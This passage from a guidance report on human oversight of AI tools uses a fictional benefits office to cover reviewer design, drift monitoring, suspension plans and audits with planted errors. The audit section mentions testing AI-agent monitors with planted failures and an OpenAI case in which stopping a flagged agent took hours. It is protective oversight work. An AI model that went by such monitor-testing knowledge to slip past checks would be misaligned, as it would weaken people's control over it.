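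Rotation can also mean replacing reviewers after a fixed term. The EDPS takes this idea from Laux, who suggests it for auditors and review panels to keep them from growing too close to the institution or the provider. The case for it rests more on argument than evidence. It makes more sense for those who check the caseworkers than for the caseworkers themselves, because an office that regularly replaced its caseworkers would lose the people who best know the tool's mistakes.

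### A second reviewer

Two people can review a claim one after the other or separately. The first method takes less work if the second person only glances at the result, but she may then follow her colleague as readily as she would follow the tool. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they were told it came from an AI or from a human expert.

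Separate review takes much more staff time. Suppose two caseworkers each decide all 2,000 selected claims without seeing the other's decision, and a third settles their disagreements. With the catch rate and false override rate used earlier, a single reviewer leaves 206 wrong decisions among these claims. If the three people's mistakes were unrelated, separate review would leave about 131 but take about 380 more hours a month. The real gain would probably be smaller, because people who read the same file tend to make some of the same mistakes.

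A second reviewer may not be the best use of those hours. A Swedish trial of 105,934 women compared AI-supported reading of breast scans with the standard reading by two people. The AI-supported method found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard method, and took 44% less reading work. That result is weak evidence about benefit claims, but it is a reason to test double review before paying for it. The office could start the test with refusals that might cause someone to lose their home.

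### Targets and feedback

Even a caseworker with the documents, authority and time to review a case can have a reason to approve wrong refusals. The EDPS gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019 and sent debt notices to welfare recipients when two sets of income records didn't match. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but managers set targets for the number issued, and many employees processed them without proper review.

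The benefits office should therefore not give caseworkers targets for claims per day, money saved or overrides. If a backlog builds, the system owner should have to add staff or change which claims go to review. Delay harms people who are waiting for money, so someone must answer for it, but a caseworker who is punished for a slow decision will learn to approve doubtful refusals.

Feedback is a better way to influence her work, but feedback from appeals alone can mislead her. People appeal against wrong refusals but not wrong payments, so she would gradually become too willing to pay. The office should re-examine a random sample of her decisions and tell her about both kinds of error. Checking eight decisions a month for each of five caseworkers would take about 27 hours of staff time a month if two experienced colleagues each spent twenty minutes on every file.

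The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study asked for this kind of feedback, and Sterz and colleagues cite research suggesting that it makes work more motivating. Neither is direct evidence that feedback raises the catch rate. Airport security uses a more developed version, in which software adds fictional threats to X-ray images and immediately tells the screener whether she spotted them.

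### The people around the reviewer

The measures so far treat oversight as an interaction between one caseworker and one tool. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of oversight depends more on relationships between people. Professionals develop their judgement by working with others, so a caseworker doesn't bring a fixed amount of expertise to the tool.

Relationships with colleagues may suffer first. A confident score or a well-written answer can make asking a colleague seem unnecessary. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the more affirming models. A caseworker who gets used to such affirmation may find a colleague's criticism harder to take.

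Banks also wants professionals and developers to work together, and developers to study the workplace instead of just consulting an expert or two. A developer who spent a day in the benefits office might notice that caseworkers never open the bank statements because the page takes a minute to load. Caseworkers can also learn from contact with claimants, for example by phoning the freelance musician. Managers matter too, since the Polish advisers' power to override depended on what their managers would tolerate.

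Banks offers a theory and doesn't test whether better relationships lead reviewers to catch more errors. Close colleagues can also reinforce each other's prejudices, for instance if everyone in the office believes that freelancers hide their income. A weekly half-hour discussion of disputed claims would still be worth trying, as long as each caseworker records her own decision first.

### Losing the skill to work without the tool

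People who always work with a tool may get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to help spot growths.

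After introducing the AI, the centres switched it on for some days and off for others. The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with 648 that doctors performed without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the first group and 22.4% of the second. Allowing for chance, the true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

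The study can't show that AI caused the fall, because it had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The centres also performed almost twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, partly because Poland had suspended its screening programme, so they could take more patients from the waiting list. Even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients in that period, which hints that the patients or the workload had changed. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference to the result, but the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking. All 19 doctors were very experienced and used the same AI system.

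A later study found no clear loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 doctors in Norway and 5,013 colonoscopies they performed before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before they had the AI and 27.2% after they lost it. Less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant after adjustment. Pedersen and colleagues also mention a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline.

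Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped, so any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. The Polish study is closer to the benefits office, where the tool stays in use but might temporarily break down. The Norwegian study could also have missed a loss among the less experienced doctors, who had about 17 months more practice by the last phase and might otherwise have improved.

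Institutions can take precautions before they settle this question. Mori and colleagues advise hospitals to monitor doctors' detection rates before, during and after adopting AI, and say that hospitals might need a period without it to measure doctors' own ability. They acknowledge that this is expert opinion. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* proposes regular cases with the AI switched off. It recommends comparing cases of similar difficulty, because people tend to get more help with hard cases, which could otherwise make the help seem to worsen their performance.

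In the benefits office, the caseworker already gets some practice by deciding each claim before she sees the recommendation. But the tool still chooses which claims she sees and may extract the income figures for her, so she should also spend one day a month processing ordinary claims by hand from start to finish. The office has to decide these claims anyway, so the main drawback is the slower pace. None of the studies tested how much practice is enough, so the office should compare her results with those of staff working alone in the pilot, and give her more practice if her results get worse.

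### A job specification for a benefits-office reviewer

The figures below suit the fictional office, and other institutions should set their own after a pilot.

| Part of the job | Specification |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Correct the tool's wrong recommendations, especially wrong refusals. |
| Knowledge | Know the benefit rules, what the tool's scores mean and which claims it handles badly. |
| Information | See the full file beside the recommendation, with links to the documents it relies on. Phone the claimant if facts are missing. |
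| Method | Record a decision and one reason before the recommendation appears. If the two differ, check the file again. |
| Authority | Change a refusal to a payment without permission. Get a colleague to confirm a change from payment to refusal, or any change to a claim from the random sample. Send a group of claims to manual processing if the tool seems to be failing. |
| Workload | Review for at most four hours a day, or about 22 claims at an average of 11 minutes. Take longer over difficult claims. |
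| Training | Before starting, practise on a mixture of right and wrong recommendations from the pilot. Repeat this after major updates. |
| Practice without the tool | Process ordinary claims by hand for one day a month. |
| Feedback | Each month, discuss eight randomly chosen decisions that experienced colleagues have re-examined. |
| Appraisal | The supervisor considers accuracy and the quality of reasons. Speed, savings and the number of overrides don't count. |
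| Contacts | Discuss disputed claims with colleagues every week. Report faults to the system owner, and explain them to the provider's developers when they visit. |
| Responsibility | Answer for careless decisions made with the necessary documents, time and authority. The system owner answers if any of these was missing. |

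## Running, changing and retiring the system

Even a well-supported caseworker sees only one claim at a time, so after launch the office needs records it can add up across claims. It should also decide in advance what it will do when the totals look wrong.

### What to record about each decision

*Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (Phiri, 2026), posted on a European Commission forum, asks whether a hospital could show, six months after a clinician overrode an AI recommendation, what the clinician saw, which version of the model produced it, and whether the clinician could still intervene. Phiri thinks many organisations could show only that an override happened. Royce Priem replied that some of these facts exist only at the moment of the decision, so nobody can reconstruct them later unless a system recorded them then. These are practitioners' impressions rather than survey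 results, but Priem's point is hard to dispute.

The table shows an invented record from the benefits office.

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Input | Application form, payslips and bank statements, as they stood on 4 March 2027 |
| Versions | Model 3.2, payslip reader 1.9, benefit rules of January 2027 |
| Output as shown | "Refuse", monthly income €2,000, link to a payslip for €400 |
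| Reviewer's first judgement | "Refuse, income over the limit", entered at 10:19, before the recommendation appeared |
| Time spent | File open from 10:12 to 10:21, bank statements open for 40 seconds |
| Power to intervene | Letter not yet sent, caseworker able to change the result |
| Final result and reason | Refused at 10:21, "income €100 over the limit" |
| Later events | None yet |

The length of time a file was open is the easiest part to misread, because nobody may have been reading it. The times are more useful across many claims. For example, forty refusals in a row at ten seconds each would need explaining.

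The office should keep the same record for claims that nobody reviewed, leaving the reviewer's parts blank. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, describes logs scattered across different systems as a common obstacle. The provider may hold the version numbers while the benefits office holds the caseworker's reasons, so both sets of records need the same claim number. Once a month, someone could try to rebuild ten randomly chosen decisions from the records. The office should keep the records until the last possible appeal is over, which may take longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum for logs.

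### Problems that no single file shows

A tool can become less accurate after launch because claimants, wages or documents have changed. This is one form of *drift*. A caseworker is unlikely to notice it because she has always seen some wrong recommendations. Discrimination can be just as hard to notice. If the tool refuses 20% of men and 25% of women in similar circumstances, a caseworker cannot see the difference in any one woman's file.

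HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, had this problem when it used flight records to look for people still claiming Child Benefit after moving abroad. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 people between August and October 2025. Staff made the decisions using data matching rather than an AI system, but an office with an AI tool could make the same mistakes. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home by land through Ireland seemed never to have returned, so each file on its own looked like that of someone who had emigrated. HMRC's chief executive told Parliament in a letter (Marks, 2026) that about 61% of the people in all closed cases turned out to be eligible, compared with 90% (744 of 826) in Northern Ireland.

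Phone calls could have given HMRC an earlier warning. In the week starting 15 September, it handled about 4 calls for every 100 active enquiries, and two weeks later it handled 13. HMRC had expected more calls as it opened more enquiries, but calls rose faster than enquiries did. HMRC recognised the need to act around mid-October, and it opened more than 14,000 enquiries after the week in which the figure reached 13. The increase didn't prove that anything was wrong, because the figure had also reached 10 in August, when there were few enquiries, but it was a good reason to re-examine some cases.

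Hospitals often lack such measures too. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US regulator had a plan for monitoring after deployment. The paper recommends separate tests for a change in the data and a loss of performance. In the benefits office, refusals might rise because local wages have gone up, and the tool may be right to refuse more people. Comparing this month's incomes with last month's would show the change in wages. To find out whether the tool is making more mistakes, the office needs correct answers to check it against, which its monthly random sample provides.

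| Measure | What it can reveal | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims refused in each group | A fault or discrimination affecting one group | Weekly |
| Incomes, types of work and missing documents | A change in who applies or what they send | Weekly |
| Calls per 100 open claims | Trouble that claimants notice first | Weekly |
| Wrong refusals and wrong payments in the random sample | Drift | Monthly, added up over six months |
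| Overrides by group and direction | Claims the tool handles badly, or caseworkers who override too readily | Monthly |
| Successful appeals by group | Wrong refusals that reviewers missed | Monthly |
| Results on a fixed set of past claims | A change in the tool itself | Weekly and after every update |

The office also has to decide how large a change should set off an alert. If a group makes *n* claims a week and the office normally refuses a share *p* of them, the standard deviation of the weekly refusal rate is

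*√(p(1 − p)/n)*

Suppose 300 claims a week come from people whose employers pay them weekly, and the office normally refuses 20% of them. The standard deviation of the weekly refusal rate is then 2.3 percentage points. If the office sets an alert three standard deviations above the normal rate, at about 27%, and monitors ten such groups, it could expect a false alarm about once every 15 months. For a group that makes only 20 claims a week, the alert wouldn't go off until the rate reached about 47%, so the office should combine several weeks or re-examine those claims by hand.

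An alert doesn't prove discrimination, because groups can differ in income or family size. It tells the office whose files to re-examine.

### Escalating a warning and suspending the tool

Rao and colleagues report that participants in NIST's workshops said the plan for responding to a detected anomaly was often unclear. The benefits office could adopt the plan below, with limits that suit its size.

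| Trigger | Who acts | Time limit | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A caseworker sees the same error twice | Caseworker | Same day | Tell the system owner, and send similar claims to manual processing if the tool seems to be failing |
| A measure crosses its alert level | System owner | End of the next working day | Have the validator re-examine 30 affected decisions |
| Three of the 30 share a fault | System owner | Two hours | Suspend the tool for the affected group |
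| Nobody has found the cause after two working days, or several groups are affected | Executive | Same day | Suspend all refusals by the tool |
| The fault has led to any wrong refusals | Executive | Next working day | Inform the board, the provider and any regulator that the law requires |

The plan should give a name, a phone number and a deputy for each role. If the system owner misses a time limit, the decision should pass to the executive automatically.

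Suspending part of a system is often enough. In a hospital example in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a clinical lead suspends an AI tool only for the affected conditions, then informs the digital health team and the vendor. It should be easier to stop a tool than to restart it. In the benefits office, the system owner can suspend the system on suspicion, but only the executive can restart it, after reading the validator's written opinion.

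The office then needs a way to keep paying people, and it may be unable to keep a promise to "process claims by hand". About 2,300 claims arrive each week. If each takes 20 minutes by hand, they would take about 770 hours, but the five caseworkers have only 200 hours in total. If the office suspends only the tool's refusals, about 460 claims a week need a manual decision, which takes 153 hours. The caseworkers can manage that if they put most other work aside. The tool's payments continue, including some wrong ones, but the office can usually correct those later.

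If the tool stopped working altogether, the office would need the equivalent of about 19 full-time staff. It could arrange in advance to borrow trained staff from other departments, or to make provisional payments until caseworkers catch up. It should know exactly whom it would borrow. HMRC had planned to use experienced compliance staff, but they weren't available in time, so it used temporary staff who couldn't carry out an important check. A one-day rehearsal twice a year would show whether the fallback works.

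### Which changes need fresh approval

HMRC ran a successful pilot before it expanded the Child Benefit scheme, but then changed the process it had tested. In the pilot, staff first looked for payroll evidence that someone was still working in the UK, which removed 12% of matches. HMRC dropped this check because it was too complicated for the temporary staff. It also sent people who had travelled to certain European countries a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions, instead of a six-page one. The travel data accidentally covered five years instead of 12 months, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun.

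Staff had agreed the first two changes at a workshop. HMRC's internal auditors later found that no single senior official was responsible for the scheme and that nobody had formally assessed the risks. According to the National Audit Office, 54% of the matches HMRC investigated in the pilot were ineligible, compared with 38% in the rollout. The changes may not explain the whole difference, because HMRC also started letting people confirm their eligibility by phone, which probably made the check easier to pass.

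None of these changes involved new software, so an approval process that covered only software updates would have missed them. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) similarly treats a clinical system as changed when the record templates it reads change, as well as when its model, instructions or tools are updated.

| Change in the benefits office | What it needs |
|---|---|
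| New model, instructions, tools or payslip reader | New tests by the validator and the executive's signature |
| New population, such as a region where many people work across a border | A new pilot with that group |
| New use, such as choosing whom to investigate for fraud | A new justification, followed by every later step |
| New benefit rules | Corrected answers in the test set, then new tests |
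| Less review time, less experienced staff or a dropped check | A new comparison of staff with and without the tool |
| New wording on a help page | An entry in the change log |

The validator should test updates on two kinds of claim. A fixed set of past claims shows whether an old fault has returned, but not how the tool handles current applicants. Testing that requires new claims that caseworkers have decided without the tool. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* recommends the same combination for checking an AI "judge" that grades another AI system's output.

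Some providers release updates so often that institutions struggle to keep up, another complaint at NIST's workshops. The office can keep the old version, as its contract allows, and test the accumulated updates every three months. An urgent security patch can't wait that long, so the office could put it into use after running the fixed tests, then monitor the system daily for the first two weeks.

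### Notice, reasons and correction

Monitoring gives the office information about groups, but a claimant often knows best what is wrong with her own case. She can help only if she knows how the office reached its decision. Crick therefore treats notice, reasons, challenge and redress as parts of the same system as monitoring. He adds that a general explanation of how a tool works may reveal little about what happened in one person's case.

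A useful refusal letter might read: "We calculated your monthly income as €2,000, which is over the limit of €1,900. We used your payslip of 26 February, which shows €400 for one week. A software tool helped us make this decision." Someone who earns €400 a week can see from this that the office counted five weeks in a month, which she could not do if the letter said only that her income was too high.

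Correcting a simple mistake shouldn't require a formal appeal. HMRC eventually accepted phone calls in place of documents, and when it restarted the scheme in March 2026, it gave people a month to prove their eligibility before suspending payments. The benefits office could let claimants correct a figure by phone or online and have a caseworker review the correction within two working days. It should also keep paying people who already receive benefits while it checks, unless there is strong evidence of fraud.

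If the claimant still disagrees, someone who didn't make the first decision should hear the appeal. That person needs the whole file and the power to change the result, and should form a view before looking at the tool's recommendation or the first caseworker's reasons. Otherwise, the appeal may repeat the original mistake.

### Why few appeals don't mean few mistakes

American health insurance has unusually good data on appeals. Medicare Advantage plans, which are private and mainly cover older people, often require approval before treatment. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) found that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed only 11.5% of these denials, but 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least partly.

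KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) has the newest figures, which cover 2025. The six largest insurers denied 12% of standard requests, and 67% of appeals against those denials succeeded. KFF calculated these averages differently from the earlier ones and for fewer insurers, so they don't show that appeals have become harder to win. The new figures don't include an appeal rate, so 11.5% is still the latest available.

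Not all of these denials involved AI. Insurers use AI as one of several tools for reviewing requests, and the figures don't separate out the decisions it influenced. A bill in Congress would require Medicare Advantage plans to report how many requests they approve or deny using technology such as AI.

A successful appeal doesn't always mean that the insurer made a mistake, since the first request may have lacked a document. People with strong cases may also be more likely to appeal, so the 80% rate may not apply to the roughly 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed. Still, if only one in ten of those was wrong, that would be about 360,000 wrong denials, almost as many as the 380,000 that appeals overturned.

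The benefits office therefore can't treat a low number of appeals as evidence that its refusals are correct. This is another reason to keep re-examining refusals at random, including those a caseworker approved.

When a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Two other types of insurance in KFF's analysis lack this step, and their appeals succeed less often (47% and 43%). The US health department's inspector general has suggested that automatic review may lead Medicare Advantage insurers to take the first appeal more seriously. The patients and treatments also differ, so automatic review may not fully explain the gap. Still, the benefits office could try automatic outside review for refusals that might lead to someone losing their home.

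### A faulty update in the benefits office

This invented incident assumes that national law lets the tool refuse some claims without review. On 1 March 2027, the provider updates the payslip reader, which converts weekly wages into a monthly income. The old version multiplied them by 4.33, the average number of weeks in a month. The new one multiplies by 5, which overstates the income of people paid weekly by about 15%. In its notice, the provider describes the change only as "improved payslip reading". Because the main model's version number stays the same, the system owner doesn't send the update for approval.

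| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 1 March | The provider installs the update. |
| Monday 8 March | The weekly report shows that the office refused 102 of 300 claims from people paid weekly. That is 34%, compared with the usual 20% and an alert level of 27%. |
| Tuesday 9 March | The validator re-examines 30 of the refusals and finds the same fault in 12. By the end of the day, the system owner has suspended the tool for people paid weekly, and caseworkers take over their claims. |
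| Wednesday 10 March | The executive informs the board and the provider. The office saves the logs and searches them for every weekly-paid claim that the new reader handled. It finds 420, including 143 refusals. |
| Friday 12 March | Caseworkers finish re-examining the 143, each taking claims that a colleague had handled. The fault caused 59 wrong refusals. |
| Tuesday 16 March | The office has phoned all 59 people, apologised and paid what it owes them, including bank charges caused by the delay. |
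| Monday 22 March | The provider's corrected reader passes tests on the fixed set and on 200 fresh claims from people paid weekly. |
| Monday 5 April | The executive restarts the tool for this group. For four weeks, a caseworker checks every refusal. |

The office's overall refusal rate rose only from 20% to just under 22%, which managers could easily have put down to a bad week. Caseworkers had reviewed 21 of the 59 wrong refusals, including the one in the record above, and approved them all. They had judged each claim before seeing the recommendation, but using a screen that showed the wrong monthly income. The link led to a genuine payslip, so nothing looked wrong. Only 4 of the 59 people had asked for a correction by 9 March. Without the weekly report, the office would have kept wrongly refusing about 42 more people a week.

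The system owner should answer for these refusals, because he let the update through and the caseworkers had relied on a figure the office gave them. He now sends every change to the reader for approval, adds more weekly-paid claims to the fixed tests, and has the screen show how the tool calculated the income.

The office found the 59 through its own records and didn't wait for them to complain. HMRC eventually did something similar when it ran the payroll check on people whose payments it had already suspended, and by mid-November it had automatically reinstated 5,327 payments. But it compensated only people who could show financial loss or distress, and by April 2026 it had paid a total of £3,200 to 51 people. HMRC pointed to the low levels of complaints and compensation when discussing claimants' experience. Those low levels are weak evidence that few people suffered, because people rarely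 challenge decisions. HMRC also couldn't tell the National Audit Office how long people had waited on average for their payments to resume.

HMRC restarted more carefully, opening only 50 enquiries a week at first and checking the quality of every one. According to Marks, almost half of the about 650 cases closed by late July 2026 turned out to be ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout. HMRC had closed only a small share of the new cases, so the figure may change.

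### Retiring the tool

An office may retire a tool because it has become less accurate, the benefit rules have changed or the provider has stopped supporting it. The executive should set a date for the tool's last recommendation and decide who will finish the open claims. Any replacement AI tool needs its own pilot and approval.

Appeals can arrive after the contract ends, so before then the office must copy its records into a form it can read without the provider's software. The records should include the output as caseworkers saw it, since it may be impossible to run the old version again. The office should then have the provider return or delete claimants' data and confirm in writing that it has done so. The office should also find out where else the tool's results have gone. If another agency still has a note that the tool flagged someone's income as suspicious, that note can keep causing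 harm after the tool is retired.

Retirement is also the last good chance to look for old mistakes. Reviewing selected claims would leave 356 wrong decisions a month, as calculated earlier, or about 12,800 over three years of use. The office can't re-examine all 360,000 claims from that period, but it can start with refusals in groups where the tool had a known fault. If the office retires the tool because of such a fault, it should reopen every refusal that the fault may have affected, whether or not the person appealed.

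Ending dependence on the provider takes longer than cancelling the contract. By the time the office cancels, some caseworkers may never have processed a full week of claims by hand, and the office may have cut the posts needed for manual processing. Before the switch-off date, it should restore the staff and training, then process a growing share of claims without the tool. If waiting times become too long when 30% of claims are processed this way, the office still has time to hire more people.

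## Auditing whether the oversight is real

Monitoring can show the benefits office that some refusals were wrong, but not whether the caseworkers' reviews help. The EDPS calls human oversight meaningful, rather than a procedural formality, if people's active involvement improves the decisions. The office's internal auditor, who answers to the board, can check for improvement with six tests. Reading documents is the test that takes the least work, and it can reveal that oversight is missing. To find out whether oversight works, the auditor has to plant errors and try to stop the tool.

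### Reading appointments and authority

The auditor begins with job descriptions, training records and reporting lines. *Human review*, part of the audit guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says reviewers should be qualified, independent and able to influence senior managers' decisions. An institution that contracts out the reviews should also check that they happen at the right stage.

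A caseworker's job description may include a power that she can't use in the software. The auditor should therefore log in as a caseworker, open a test claim, and try to change "refuse" to "pay". If the change requires a supervisor's code, the caseworker lacks the authority that the office says she has. The auditor should also ask when anyone last sent a whole group of claims to manual processing, and how their manager reacted.

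### Observing reviews

Next, the auditor watches caseworkers review claims, including those they expect to refuse, because a reviewer may be careful only with the promising ones. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring manager whose software sorts applicants by colour. The manager properly considers the successful candidates' scores and answers but rejects the "red" ones with a click. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated decisions.

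Observation can also reveal whether a person or an AI is doing the reviewing. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a 404 Media report that several contractors who graded AI answers for OpenAI lost their jobs because they had used AI to do the grading. Their grades might have looked normal in a log.

People tend to take more care when someone is watching. The auditor should therefore also pick ten of last week's decisions and, without warning, ask the caseworker to explain each one from the file. In 2019 the ICO similarly advised institutions to look out for reviewers who routinely agree with the system and can't show that they assessed the case, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019).

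### Comparing time available with time needed

The auditor can find out how long a proper review takes by asking two experienced caseworkers from another team to decide 30 ordinary claims with no target to meet. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests comparing the median review time with the time available and checking the length of the queue.

An auditor can learn more from the shortest reviews than from the median review time, which can be low because a good caseworker is quick with simple files. If the bank statements take 40 seconds to load and a third of refusals take less than 30 seconds, nobody read the statements in those cases.

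### Planting cases with known errors

A *planted case* is a made-up claim for which the auditor already knows the right answer. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites as precedents the fictional threats used in airport security and the samples that US clinical laboratories must process, whose results the testers know but keep secret.

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, a lab that tests AI systems, want similar tests for the people who check AI agents at AI companies. Outside testers have already planted failures to see what the companies' automated monitors miss, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers behind those monitors. They propose planting flaws across all the agents' activity, so that the test also counts flaws that never reach a human reviewer.

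The same choice matters in the benefits office. An auditor who plants errors only among the 2,000 claims selected for review tests the caseworkers, while one who plants them among all 10,000 tests the whole arrangement. With the earlier figures, caseworkers catch 60% of the errors in the claims they review but only 42% of all the tool's errors.

The claimants must be fictitious, so that no real household loses money. Someone on the audit team must answer the phone if a caseworker calls a claimant, and must withdraw the claim before the office pays it. Two experts should work out the right answer from the law, since the office's manual may contain the mistake. The auditor also needs planted cases in which the tool is right, to see how often caseworkers wrongly overrule it. The ICO suggests a harder test, "mystery shopping", in which a reviewer who disagrees with the AI receives deliberately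 misleading information. The auditor can then see whether the reviewer sticks to a correct judgement under pressure.

### What 30 catches out of 50 can show

Suppose the auditor plants 50 wrong recommendations among the selected claims, and caseworkers correct 30. The catch rate is 60%, but another 50 cases might have given a different figure. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives a plausible range for the true rate:

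*(h + z²/2n ± z√(h(1 − h)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)*

Here *h* is the measured catch rate (0.6), *n* is the number of planted errors (50), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 46% to 72%.

The auditor can conclude that caseworkers catch a good share of errors like these but miss more than a quarter of them. The auditor can also reject any claim the office has made to its board that reviewers catch 90%. But the auditor can't say that caseworkers catch most errors, because the true rate could be as low as 46%, or that they have got worse since a pilot in which they caught 70%. Nor can the auditor use the test to rank individuals. If each of the five caseworkers saw ten of the errors, one who caught six could have a true rate from about 31% to 83%, so it would be unfair to discipline anyone on that basis.

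To tell whether review helps, the auditor needs to know how often caseworkers wrongly change correct recommendations, as well as the catch rate. Suppose the auditor also planted 200 correct recommendations, and caseworkers changed 8 of them. The false override rate is then 4%, with a range of about 2% to 8%. Even with the worst plausible figures for both rates, the break-even point, *f/(f + h)*, is about 14%. The tool is wrong on 17.5% of the selected claims, so the auditor can conclude that reviewing them removes more errors than it adds, as long as the planted cases resemble real ones.

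The same results aren't enough to decide whether caseworkers should review all 10,000 claims, because the tool is wrong on 5% of them and the break-even error rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 14%. Planting four times as many errors would roughly halve the range for the catch rate. But the 250 planted cases already take about 46 hours to review at 11 minutes each, so the auditor might prefer to spread a larger test over a year.

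### How planted cases can mislead

Planted cases can look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 airport screeners to rate 600 images with planted threats. Screeners had caught 88% of such images at work. The raters judged 34% of the 600 to contain a visible flaw or an unlikely scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The 88% may therefore overstate how well screeners would find a weapon that someone had tried to hide. In a benefits office, planted payslips in the wrong font could inflate the measured detection rate in the same way.

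Planting cases can also improve the performance it is supposed to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a T or an O among similar letters. The targets were rare, which makes people more likely to miss them. In one experiment with 81 students, adding trials with planted targets raised detection of the other targets from 68.7% to 74.4%. The gain was clear only for the letter that appeared in most of the planted trials. An office that plants mainly misread payslips may therefore make its caseworkers better at spotting misread payslips, then report a catch rate that doesn't apply to other errors. The improvement is a decent reason to plant cases all year, though searching for letters on a screen is very different from reviewing benefit claims.

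The choice of errors to plant also matters, because it is easier to insert a mistake than to think of something that ought to be there and remove it. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which Litvak had created by deleting information. Human reviewers may miss different kinds of errors, but the auditor should plant some claims with a missing document as well as some with a wrong number.

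Caseworkers must also believe the mistake came from the tool. Monash University's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, who were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they thought an AI had given it than if they thought a person had. So a test that presented the errors as a colleague's could make oversight of the tool look better than it is.

People who suspect a test behave differently, even when the cases are realistic, so Pistillo and colleagues think such tests plausibly overstate detection in ordinary work. The auditor should treat the 60% as probably an overestimate. The office should tell caseworkers that planted cases exist, since secret tests would damage trust, but it should not say when they will appear. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends keeping the set of cases secret and replacing them regularly.

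### Why an override rate proves little

An institution may offer its override rate as evidence that reviewers are paying attention. Suppose caseworkers override 100 of 10,000 recommendations, a rate of 1%. The number of wrong decisions that remain depends on how often the tool was wrong and how many of the overrides were right.

| Tool's errors | Errors left if every override is right | Errors left if every override is wrong |
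|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 0 | 200 |
| 500 (5%) | 400 | 600 |

If a tool errs in 1% of cases, perfect reviewers would override it 1% of the time. If it errs in 5% of cases, a 1% override rate means that reviewers miss at least four in five errors, which is a strong sign of rubber-stamping. Even with the more accurate tool, reviewers could reach a 1% override rate by changing only correct recommendations and leaving every error in place.

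In terms of the tool's error rate, the catch rate and the false override rate,

*override rate = e·h + (1 − e)·f*

The caseworkers who caught 60% of the tool's errors and wrongly changed 4% of its correct recommendations would override 6.8% of the 10,000 claims. They added more errors than they removed, even though that override rate looks diligent for a tool that is wrong 5% of the time. The caseworker who was reluctant to override left the fewest errors, but her override rate of about 2.2% would look lazy.

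*Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing its decisions. That is fair over thousands of cases, but with a 1% error rate, even a perfect reviewer would have about a 60% chance of finding nothing to change in 50 cases.

The auditor therefore needs to look at the overrides. A sample of 40 overrides and 40 agreements would be a reasonable start. An expert decides each claim again from scratch, and the auditor follows the caseworker's decision through to the payment, because an override doesn't help the claimant if a supervisor later reverses it or the payment system never picks it up.

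Correct overrides can also point to a fault in the tool. The ICO's draft guidance *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) notes this for cases where reviewers regularly change automated decisions that people have challenged. If most of the correct overrides in the sample concern freelancers, the system owner needs to fix how the tool handles them. The office should re-examine a caseworker's other decisions if she made most of the wrong overrides.

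### Trying the stop procedure

In the last test, the auditor has someone stop the tool. With the executive's agreement but no warning to staff, the auditor asks the caseworker on duty to send all freelancers' claims to manual processing, then times how long the tool continues to decide any of them. It's best to do this on a day when the system owner is away, because a fault could occur on such a day.

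Noticing a problem can be much quicker than stopping it. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which the monitoring system flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Stopping the run took another two and a half hours.

The auditor should also look for decisions that the tool has made but the institution has not yet issued. If the tool refuses a claim at ten and the letter goes to the printer at four, stopping the tool at noon doesn't help that claimant unless someone also stops the letter. Finally, the auditor should check that the fallback staff turn up and can do the work.

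### Robodebt
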